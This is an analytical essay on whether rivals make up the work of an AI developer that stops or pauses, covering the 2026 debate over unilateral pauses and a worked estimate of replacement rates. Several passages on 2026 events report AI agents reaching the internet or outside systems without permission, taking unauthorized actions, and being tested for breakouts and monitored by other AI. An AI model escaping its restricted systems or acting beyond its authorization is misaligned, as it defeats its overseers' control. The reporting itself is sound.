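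Frontier developers sell similar models to many of the same customers, so the closest comparison is with drugs that treat the same disease by the same mechanism. But the reason for stopping would matter to rivals, as it would to investors. If a developer stopped because making its models larger no longer improved them, its rivals would have reason to doubt their own next training runs. If it stopped because a model had become dangerously capable, they would learn that its methods worked, which might encourage them. A closure unrelated to the technology would resemble the failure of a drug with a different mechanism. After failures of that kind, competitors became more likely to continue developing their own drugs, but only in markets with little competition. Frontier AI has few competitors, so some rivals might become more determined to continue.

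Krieger recorded whether competitors abandoned existing projects, not whether they enlarged them or started new ones, so R can't be calculated from the results. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied spending directly, using internal records from ten large drug companies, and found that competitors' investments were only weakly related. That would put most values of b near 0. But patents protect a drug company's discoveries for years, while an AI developer may lose its advantage within months.

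### The argument over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who mostly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic argued publicly about whether a company should stop alone. Their arguments depend on different predictions about what rivals would do, but they seldom put numbers on those predictions.

Alexander began the dispute at the end of October by criticizing what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He defines it as the view that companies, employees and countries are obliged to stop on their own, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. He would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to follow Plan C, in which they would get as far ahead as they could, then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted. During the pause they would use their most advanced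 models for alignment research and release the result just before less careful companies caught up.

Alexander's objection to stopping alone assumes only that less careful rivals would carry on, not that they would speed up. If R were 0, they would still reach dangerous capabilities, but later and without a more careful company ahead of them. An R near 1 would strengthen his objection, because stopping would gain hardly any time. It could also undermine Plan C, because the less careful companies might speed up during the joint pause and use up the lead early. Alexander presents continued racing as a situation to prepare for and does not estimate how rivals would react.

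It is also unclear how much time Plan C would provide. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters.

The economics writer Nicholas Decker supports Alexander with an argument close to the *Racing to the Precipice* model. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that developers need a lead and some market power to take precautions. If the leaders paused, he writes, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. The trailing companies can catch up at an R of 0, so his argument depends on a prediction he asserts without testing, about how carefully they would work rather than how much more work they would do.

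In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. That duty doesn't depend on the replacement rate, unless a rate near 1 counts as such a reason. But he also argues that advancing capabilities uses up valuable time, which is true of a single company only if rivals would replace less than all of its work. He thinks that people who quit while raising the alarm influence others, which would lower the replacement rate further. He accepts that the world may well end up without a global pause and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he expects reasonable versions of SURA to improve the chances even then.

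Vitalik Buterin (2026), founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly racing for national dominance, because in both cases a group that considers itself the good side accelerates before the bad side can. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. This rule can recommend stopping whatever the value of R. It is more persuasive if efforts are complements, since one group's racing then provokes others to race, but Buterin defends it as ethics, not as a forecast.

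Alexander's reply, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, was that countries should avoid war but shouldn't surrender alone, and should seek mutual disarmament but not give up their nuclear weapons while their enemies keep them. A country that disarms alone is worse off even if its enemy builds no extra weapons, so this comparison again requires only that rivals carry on. Pace prefers to compare AI developers to two militias, one planning to overthrow the Mexican government and the other planning to do so first and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the first militia would have no reason to reward the second. This comparison assumes that any group that succeeds is dangerous and that a government can stop them all. If it can, the rate at which they would replace one another hardly matters.

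### Pausing to see whether others follow

Irving objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of stopping alone. In Irving's plan, the company defines its own pause, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and resumes training if the others don't join. In the earlier example, a leader with a three-month lead delayed the frontier by two months if it paused for two months and its rivals carried on as planned. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the others join and everyone stops for a year, the expected delay is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12, or three months. A small chance of a negative R therefore raises the expected delay by half, and the company does not have to be confident that others will follow.

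The plan works less well if rivals speed up during the two months, because the company could resume in second place. It also requires the company to judge whether others are following. A competitor might announce a pause and keep training, or slow down because its data centre was late. Irving says that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence, so he doubts that a conditional pause is always easier to obtain than a simple one. He defends the plan on the grounds that the company would lose little if nobody followed, rather than with evidence that anyone would.

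Amodei's position holds only if rivals react differently to different kinds of restraint. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Yet he also says that Anthropic's example leads other companies to adopt better safety practices, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". According to him, when new recruits tell the companies they turned down that a particular practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become more interested in it. On his account, then, companies that compete for the same staff tend to copy each other's safety practices.

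Amodei's evidence is his own experience with practices that help a company recruit. Rivals can copy those without falling behind, so the evidence doesn't show that they would copy a slower pace. He wants governments and industry to govern the pace together, which would not require companies to follow one another voluntarily. Gan's results give some support to that preference. In the three-company example, racing companies pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while the pace that is best for them jointly would take 69 months. If one company adopted that pace alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way to it.

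AI developers' shared rules so far don't limit how fast they can go. In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster.

### Chinese developers as a separate case

Arguments about China often combine a prediction about what Chinese developers want to do with one about what they can do. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, an opponent of a pause warns that the Chinese "would train faster than ever" while Americans paused. Chinese developers may want to, but their shortage of chips limits how much they could speed up.

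Suppose an American developer supplies a fifth of the world's AI capability and Chinese developers supply a tenth. If the American developer stopped, the Chinese developers would have to double their output to replace half of its contribution. They would also have fewer new American methods and models to copy. But a state can fund AI without expecting a profit, so over a longer period its response could be larger than a company's.

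Rivals can catch up with a developer that stops more easily than they can replace its lost work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer stopped for longer than that, Chinese developers could take the lead without speeding up. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states therefore applies even if b is 0, provided that all the American developers stop. It is a much weaker argument against a pause by one of them, because the others would still be ahead of China.

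Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could gain by using up its lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

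Lifland's plan has the best chance if China responds to American restraint by slowing down too. He does not claim that China certainly would, and the provision for resuming limits the harm if it doesn't. States might also have reasons to pause that companies lack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a competition in which two states each choose whether to race or pause, and a catastrophe would ruin both. The leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. China is currently behind, so on this account it would find a pause harder to accept than the United States would, unless it thought the danger was great or the gap too wide to close.

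Contact between the two governments has so far gone little further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. Beijing would also have little reason to change its plans if one American company paused while the rest continued. An analyst estimating R for a single company could reasonably set the Chinese b close to 0, but would need a new estimate for a pause by the whole American industry.

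## What the pauses and withdrawals of 2026 show

Between June and November 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, OpenAI twice halted parts of its training, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. If rivals hurry to replace a frontier developer that stops or slows, some sign of it might appear in the months around these events.

| Event | Began | Ended | Became public |
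|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | From 1 July, in stages | At once |
| OpenAI's two-week halt of reinforcement learning | July or August | By 18 August | In outline on 7 August, in detail on 18 August |
| OpenAI's halt of frontier training | 20 September | 1 October | 25 September; the restart on 23 October |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | November | January 2027 at the earliest | 30 November |

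### The forced withdrawal in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, in a letter dated 30 June and quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to US organisations.

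The order restricted access to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. But export rules treat access by a foreign employee inside the United States as an export, so the order may have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from using the two models. That would have slowed its research a little.

Customers could switch to an older Claude model or to a rival. Those who had built the withdrawn models into internal tools and automated agents had to move these to other models without warning. Anthropic soon made up for any business it lost to rivals. It earned more revenue in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, though this does not show how much more it would have earned without the interruption.

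### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI paused some training after AI agents in training or testing got onto the internet or into outside systems without permission. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold indefinitely but continued smaller runs and tests. It also delayed much of the research using Astra, which it had not yet released, until more secure systems were ready. These measures applied to research, so customers kept the models they already had.

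*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept its chips and staff and shifted resources towards safety. Some of the slowdown will outlast the halt, because OpenAI now has other AI systems watch its most capable models during training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power those models use when running. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves a sixth less computing power for the monitored work, a loss of two months' worth over a year, compared with two weeks for the halt itself. A rival that adopted the same monitoring would also slow down.

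Anthropic responded publicly that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", which suggests that he expected others to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

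The September halt was shorter but broader. It covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of OpenAI's most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the halt, OpenAI tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The agents also needed chips, so the halt in training does not mean that the hardware was idle or available for others to rent.

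President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Anthropic kept releasing models: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Fable 5.2 took the record on Epoch AI's capability index from OpenAI seven weeks after OpenAI's second halt began.

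Anthropic's releases do not show that it took advantage of the halt, because a company that carried on as planned would have released its models too. Seven weeks is very little time to plan, train and test a new model, so the halt could at most have changed the release date of one that was already well advanced. Anthropic had also sped up for other reasons. METR attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI's help with research.

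### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's delay is the longest of these research interruptions, and Amodei says that no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas reports that it is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens of others had already moved. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

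The company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days. As AI does more of the research, such a wait will slow progress more, because staff must work with an older model in the meantime.

OpenAI published the essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day, 30 November. In it, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They were responding to the same public debate, though not necessarily to Anthropic's delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

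ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Investors who expected rivals to take a large part of Anthropic's business during the delay would presumably have sold. But the shares had been trading for only 11 days and their price was swinging widely, so the rise is weak evidence.

### How an event study would work

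Economists use event studies to measure how news affects share prices. They estimate what the price would have been without the news, usually from its movements over the preceding months, and treat the difference between the actual price and the estimate as the effect. An analyst could use the same method to measure how a pause affects rivals' behaviour.

The forecast has to allow for the industry's growth. At the rate given earlier, the computing capacity added each quarter rises by about 11 per cent in six weeks even if no developer stops, so simply comparing the weeks before and after a pause would count that growth as replacement.

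A comparison group helps to remove changes that would have happened anyway:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

In the June case, the affected group could be coding, where Claude is especially popular, and the comparison group could be role-play. Suppose rivals' coding traffic on OpenRouter rose from 100 units a day to 130 in the week after 12 June, while their role-play traffic rose from 100 to 110. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 20 units a day. The analyst should then repeat the calculation for ordinary weeks. If differences of 20 are common when no developer has withdrawn a model, the June result is weak evidence of an effect.

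If rivals' coding traffic rose when Fable 5 was withdrawn and fell when the model returned, the withdrawal probably caused both changes. The analyst would also have to separate customers who switched to a rival from those who fell back on an older Claude model, since only the first group belongs in a diversion ratio.

Other outcomes take longer to respond. The times in the table are rough judgements based on how quickly companies have switched models, rented chips and built data centres.

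| Outcome | Possible sign of replacement during a pause | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models through paid interfaces | Rivals' traffic rises above its trend | Days to weeks |
| Short-term chip rents | Rents rise as rivals bid for more chips | Days to weeks |
| Job postings | Rivals advertise more research and engineering posts | Weeks to months |
| Computing contracts | Rivals sign for more capacity than they had planned | Months to sign, sometimes years to deliver |
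| Release dates | Rivals' models appear earlier than planned | Weeks for a nearly finished model, a year or more for one that needs new data centres |

A developer that pauses keeps its chips, unlike one that exits, so the pause shouldn't lower chip rents. The sign that rivals are replacing it would be a rise in rents. A large contract is easy to misread as a response to a pause, because companies negotiate for months. A rival that signs a lease three weeks after a pause begins probably decided to do so before the pause.

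The comparison period should be one in which no developer had stopped or slowed, but the second half of 2026 had few such weeks. The months before 12 June would work for the June withdrawal. But the weeks before OpenAI's September halt include its own August slowdown, so a forecast based on them would start from an industry already working below its usual pace.

### Switching customers and expanding research

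A customer can switch models in days if it already has an account with a rival and the rival has chips to spare. A company needs months or years to expand its research, because it has to find chips, people or both. SpaceX's unusually quick handover of existing chips to Anthropic still took up to two months from the announcement to full use. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total. A rival that began looking for chips on the first day of either halt would probably have started using them only after OpenAI resumed.

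This makes the June withdrawal the most useful of the four events for studying customers, though it provides almost no evidence about research. For 18 days rivals could win Anthropic's customers, but they had no reason to think that Anthropic was training less. If a study found that rivals took half of the lost traffic, that would be evidence only about how far they replace its service.

Rivals can change some of their research quickly, by moving chips from customers to experiments within days or asking staff to bring forward a training run. But this would mean serving customers worse or taking staff off other projects, which is hard to justify for a pause of unknown length. When OpenAI announced its September halt, it said only that training would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so rivals could not know whether the halt would last a week or a year.

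If rivals did nothing extra during these halts, the replacement rate for research was close to 0 over two or three weeks, but it could still be high after a developer exits.

### Why the halts reveal so little

The effects were also too small to see in Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI supplies a fifth of the industry's progress and had stopped all its frontier work for 11 days, the industry would have lost about 2.2 days of progress if rivals replaced none of that work, and no progress if they replaced all of it. At the growth rates used earlier, the index rises by about 17 points a year, so the difference between a replacement rate of 0 and a rate of 1 would be about a tenth of a point, compared with the five points separating the last two record holders. The actual difference was even smaller because OpenAI halted only part of its work.

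Rivals can react to a halt only once they know about it. OpenAI gave details of its August measures after the two-week halt had ended. Rivals may have heard earlier through staff who know one another, but an outsider cannot tell when. Press reports can also be misleading about dates. Condon's report for the Associated Press described the September halt as a decision made on 25 September, five days after the halt began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so for three weeks outsiders could have thought the halt was still going on. An analyst studying daily chip rents would get different results depending on which of these dates they treated as the event.

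The greatest difficulty is that several developers faced similar alarms at once. By mid-August every major AI laboratory had reported a security incident, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar accounts of what had gone wrong, and that both partly blamed the simulated environments they use for reinforcement learning. When two companies slow down after a common shock like this, the second may be reacting to the first or to the shock itself.

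In mid-August 2026, Anthropic appeared to be carrying on while OpenAI paused. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and had paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities. The two companies therefore seem to have slowed down together, which looks like a negative replacement rate. But Anthropic paused after incidents involving its own agents, so it might have done the same if OpenAI had never stopped.

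Suppose OpenAI cuts its research by 10 units after an alarm. The same alarm leads Anthropic to cut 3 units, but Anthropic also adds 2 units because OpenAI has cut back. An outsider sees Anthropic's research fall by 1 unit and calculates a replacement rate of −0.10, when the true rate is 0.20. An outsider could also overestimate the rate. If news of hacking by AI agents made customers spend more on AI for defence, every developer might expand, and some of that expansion would look like replacement.

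A cleaner test would need a developer to stop for a reason unrelated to its rivals, such as a fire in its main data centre or a quarrel among its founders. The June order comes closest, since it applied to one company and was based on a report about one model's safeguards. But it had little effect on research, and rivals may have feared they would receive the next order.

More halts would help, because an analyst could average over many. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again. During the September halt it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If companies sometimes fail such checks for reasons specific to one company, the resulting halts will be easier to study than those of 2026. They would be more useful still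 if companies published the start and end dates as they happened.

### What Anthropic's delay could reveal in 2027

Anthropic's delay avoids some of these problems. It is longer, no particular incident prompted it, and rivals learned of it while it was still under way. But public pressure to slow down affected all the developers that autumn, so common shocks are still a problem, though a smaller one.

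An analyst would first have to establish that Anthropic had lost any work. A commenter on the forum post by StanislavKrym asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case the delay would reduce its frontier work only slightly, and rivals would have little to replace. Another commenter thinks an employee would probably expose the delay if it were a pretence. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic with Amodei's approval could in principle check how much less frontier research the company did.

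The next step is to compare rivals' release dates with their earlier plans. Suppose Anthropic had planned to release its next model on 1 May, and OpenAI had planned to release an equally capable one on 20 May. Anthropic then delays its release by six weeks, to 12 June. If OpenAI still releases its model on 20 May, it takes the lead, and the world waits only 19 days longer for that level of capability. The replacement rate is 0 because OpenAI has done nothing extra, though many people would call this replacement. An earlier release, say on 5 May, would suggest that OpenAI had sped up, though it might also have cut its safety tests short.

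Outsiders seldom know a company's planned release dates. They could instead use forecasts made before 30 November or delivery dates in computing contracts. Either would be more reliable than asking the company afterwards what it had planned.

Rivals' spending on research would show a reaction more directly, but the analyst would need a very accurate forecast of what they would have spent anyway. Suppose Anthropic gives up 20 units of computing power for six weeks, or 120 unit-weeks, and recovers 40 of them through smaller projects, for a net loss of 80. Over five weeks, rivals use 8 units more than the analyst had forecast. That adds up to 40 unit-weeks, a replacement rate of 0.50. But if the rivals together use about 300 units, and the forecast could be off by 5 per cent either way, the true rate could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.4.

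No single measure is likely to show conclusively how far rivals made up for Anthropic's delay. It would be evidence of high replacement if, after 30 November, rivals signed for more computing power than they had planned, short-term chip rents rose above their trend, and training runs started early. Board papers or emails that gave Anthropic's delay as the reason would be stronger evidence than any of these, and lawsuits sometimes make such documents public.

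Another test is how many of the staff Anthropic moved to safety work leave for rivals. At the company's usual departure rate of about one in ten a year, two or three of every 100 would leave by the end of February. If 15 of every 100 left, mostly for frontier jobs at rivals, the delay would have given those rivals people they could not otherwise have hired easily. Rivals would have gained almost nothing from the move if nearly all the staff stayed.

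If rivals kept to their earlier budgets and release plans, or slowed down, that would be evidence against high replacement. Amodei's claim that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices implies that some may adopt its 14-day wait or postpone a training run. If a rival did either without being prompted by a security incident, a new law or pressure from its own staff, that would be better evidence of a negative replacement rate than anything that happened in the summer of 2026.

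Amodei has said that the delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would make the case much more informative. If Anthropic supplied a fifth of the industry's progress and did no frontier work for six months, the difference between no replacement and full replacement would grow to about five weeks of progress, or 1.7 points on Epoch AI's index. That would still be hard to detect in model scores alone, but rivals would also have had time to hire people, change their research budgets and sign contracts, including leases on finished data centres.

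## Working an estimate from start to finish

This example uses an imaginary developer with a quarter of all frontier research compute and a quarter of the research staff. That size is realistic. In December 2025, OpenAI had about 28 per cent of the chips in use at the five large American developers, Google DeepMind had 26 per cent and Anthropic had 19 per cent. The other inputs are illustrative, and an analyst with better ones can use the same steps.

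### From chips and staff to a replacement rate

In the first case, the developer closes. It releases 90 per cent of its computing power, and rivals obtain 80 per cent of that. Rivals also hire 60 per cent of its staff. In the second case, the developer pauses but keeps nearly all its staff and computing power. Rivals hire only 5 per cent of its staff and obtain 8 per cent of its computing power, perhaps because it gives up some chips it had on order.

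Let s be the developer's share of the industry's inputs, k the share of its computing power that reaches rivals, and l the share of its staff. If the industry's total before the stop was 1, then afterwards:

Compute: K = (1 − s) + s × k

Staff: L = (1 − s) + s × l

Research input: F = √(K × L)

Replacement rate: R = (F − (1 − s)) / s

The square root is the earlier production function with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1. In the closure, k is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so K is 0.93. L is 0.90, which makes F about 0.915. The rivals would have had 0.75 with only their own resources, so they have restored about 0.165 of the missing 0.25, and R is about 66 per cent. In the pause, K is 0.77 and L is about 0.76, so F is about 0.766 and R is about 6 per cent.

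The developer and its rivals are the same in both cases, but R is ten times as high in the closure because the developer's chips and staff move to the rivals.

### From research input to lost months

The analyst has to decide how much the pace of progress falls when research input falls. As before, raising input to a power below 1 allows for duplicated work, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the "stepping on toes" effect. With a power of 0.6, the closure lowers the pace to 0.915^0.6, or 0.948, of what it was. The industry loses 5.2 per cent of its progress, or about 0.6 months' worth in a year. In the pause, the pace falls to 0.852 of what it was, and the industry loses about 1.8 months' worth.

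Nobody has measured the right power. Gan uses 0.5 for research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in effect uses 1, meaning that a company's research would go twice as fast if its staff worked twice as fast and had twice the compute for experiments. But the essay says adding people speeds up research much less than having the same people work faster. A closure removes people, so 1 is probably too high here.

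| Power | Months of progress lost per year: closure | Pause | If rivals replaced nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The pause sets progress back about three times as much per year as the closure at every power. But the closure is permanent, so its effect keeps adding up. A one-year pause sets progress back 1.8 months in total, and the closure, at 0.6 months a year, takes nearly three years to do the same.

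Lost progress is slightly less than the delay, because the industry has to make up the missing work at the slower pace. Work that would otherwise have taken 12 months takes 12.7 months after the closure and 14.1 months during the pause.

If the developer was ahead of its rivals, the analyst adds the loss of its lead, counting it only once. In the earlier example of a three-month lead, a capability 24 months away for the leader was 27 months' work for the runner-up. That work takes 28.5 months after a closure, and 31.7 months if the developer stays paused throughout. Measured against the original 24 months, the delays are 4.5 and 7.7 months, compared with 1.3 and 4.2 months if the developer had not been ahead.

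### Which assumptions matter most

An analyst can test the closure estimate by changing one assumption at a time. In the base case, R is 66 per cent and the loss is 0.6 months a year.

| Assumption | Range | R | Months lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips released | 0 to 100% | 29% to 70% | 1.3 to 0.6 |
| Share of released chips that rivals obtain | 36 to 100% | 46% to 75% | 1.0 to 0.5 |
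| Share of staff's work that rivals gain | 32 to 80% | 51% to 76% | 0.9 to 0.4 |
| Weight on compute | 0.3 to 0.7 | 64% to 68% | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0 to 2.58 | 60% to 66% | 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Power that converts input into pace | 0.3 to 1 | 66% | 0.3 to 1.0 |

Of these assumptions, the release of the chips affects R most. The low figure for rivals' share of the chips, 36 per cent, is the neutral starting point from earlier. The low figure for staff, 32 per cent, comes from the earlier one-year example. It suits the first year after a closure better than the base case, which is closer to what an analyst might expect later.

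The two assumptions that economists argue about most, the elasticity and the weight on compute, have little effect on R. Varying the elasticity across its range changes R by only six points because the rivals' mix of inputs stays almost the same. That range covers both of Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates, with the slightly negative one treated as zero. For the weight on compute, Redwood Research prefers 0.45 and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice of weight changes R only slightly, though it greatly affects Redwood's own estimate of how much faster AI progress becomes when AI speeds up the staff.

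The exponent has no effect on R, which the formula measures in research input, but it more than triples the loss of progress. Two analysts could agree that R is 66 per cent and still disagree about whether the closure sets the world back by ten days or a month of progress each year.

### Adding the rivals' reaction

So far the rivals have used whatever came to them and otherwise kept to their plans. To allow for a change of plan, add a reaction term q, the research that rivals add or cut by choice, as a share of what the developer used to contribute:

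F = √(K × L) + s × q

This raises or lowers R by exactly q. Gan's three-company example gives values for a negative reaction. When one company cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 per cent to almost nothing, the other two each cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. Together they cut 30 percentage points in response to the first company's cut of almost 50, so q is about −0.6. If the first company cuts only to 10 per cent, the others each cut to 46, and q is −0.2.

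In the pause, a q of −0.2 lowers R from 6 per cent to about −14 per cent and raises the loss from 1.8 to 2.2 months a year. A q of −0.6 lowers R to −54 per cent and raises the loss to 3.0 months a year. Both values of q come from a scenario in which racing is extremely dangerous and the companies know it. Zero is a reasonable starting point, and −0.2 is probably a better test than −0.6.

A positive q needs more justification, since the rivals have to get the extra research from somewhere, and the analyst should be able to say where. If q is 0.2, R during the pause is 26 per cent and the loss falls to 1.4 months. Rivals with 75 units of research would have to add 5, or about 7 per cent, for example by moving chips from customers to experiments and getting more work out of their existing staff. The departing developer's chips are already in k, so counting them again in q would inflate the estimate.

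### What happens if developers don't share what they learn

The calculation adds up all the developers' inputs as if the developers were one large laboratory. This assumes that every developer soon learns what the others discover. Gan describes an ideal version of this, in which every company publishes its findings immediately and all work from one shared frontier. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private.

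At the other extreme, each developer learns only from its own work. A rival then loses nothing when another company stops, and gains if it picks up some of that company's chips and staff. After the closure, the rivals' combined share of the industry's old compute rises from 0.75 to 0.93, and their share of its staff from 0.75 to 0.90. If they divide the gains in proportion to size, each has 24 per cent more compute and 20 per cent more staff. With a power of 0.6, each works about 13 per cent faster than before, so the closure speeds up the frontier.

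The true value is somewhere between the two extremes. The middle row below is their simple average, which is crude but shows the direction.

| How much developers learn from one another | Change in progress per year: closure | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.6 months lost | 1.8 months lost |
| Half | 0.4 months gained | 0.8 months lost |
| Nothing | 1.5 months gained | 0.2 months gained |

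None of the other assumptions turns the closure's loss into a gain within the ranges tested. On this weighting, shared knowledge must count for more than about 70 per cent for the closure to slow progress, but only more than about 8 per cent for the pause to do so. Predicting that a pause would slow the frontier is therefore much safer than predicting that a closure would.

The estimate also has to include the closed developer's lead. If that developer was three months ahead and nobody shared anything, the frontier would at first be three months behind. The runner-up, working 13 per cent faster, would take about two years to catch up with where the leader would have been, and would then move ahead of it.

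Pooling also exaggerates the loss because developers can share methods, but each pays for its own training runs. A rival's next run doesn't shrink when another company stops. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If only algorithmic progress slows, the loss is 0.4 months a year instead of 0.6 for the closure, and 1.2 instead of 1.8 for the pause.

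### Extending the estimate to later years

For a pause that lasts several years, k and l need new values each year, because rivals have time to order chips and train people. The analyst adds the new chips to k, counting only those that rivals buy because of the pause. In this example, these chips amount to 15 per cent of what the developer would have used in the second year and 40 per cent in the third.

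| Year of the pause | Share of compute replaced | Share of staff replaced | R | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5% | 6% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 19% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 48% | 30% | 39% | 1.1 |

The three years cost 4.4 months of progress. Using the first year's rate throughout would have given 5.3.

New supply can grow quickly because most of the chips the industry will use in three years have not been made yet. If sales keep growing at the rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, chips sold two years from now will provide about six times the computing power of those sold today. A developer that pauses and stops ordering leaves the chips it would have bought to other buyers.

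The source of rivals' extra chips may also change. So far rivals have been able to outbid other users, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which the two companies' combined share of the world total rises from 20 per cent to about 80 per cent within five years. Few other users would then be left to outbid, so a rival that wanted more chips because a competitor had paused would have to wait for factories to make them.

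Growth in the industry's inputs also limits how far the delay can build up. A loss of 1.8 months a year would add up to nine months after five years if those inputs stayed fixed. In Gan's model, where computing power doubles every six months, halving a company's research delays its arrival at a given capability from 18 months to only 22.1. Without that growth, it would take about 25.5 months. The delay is shorter with growth because the slower company does the later, larger part of the work with more chips than it would have had on the original schedule.

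Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, long-run progress depends on how fast computing power grows, not on how much there is. Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a steady amount of research yields less and less progress. An industry that has fallen behind still has easier discoveries left to make, so it can keep up the old pace with fewer chips.

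On that view, the delay has an upper limit. If research compute triples every year, an industry with 77 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have had needs 2.9 months of growth to make up the difference, so it stays 2.9 months behind however long the pause lasts. After the closure, the industry has 93 per cent of the chips and stays 0.8 months behind. Multiplying the yearly loss by ten would therefore overstate the delay to a capability ten years away.

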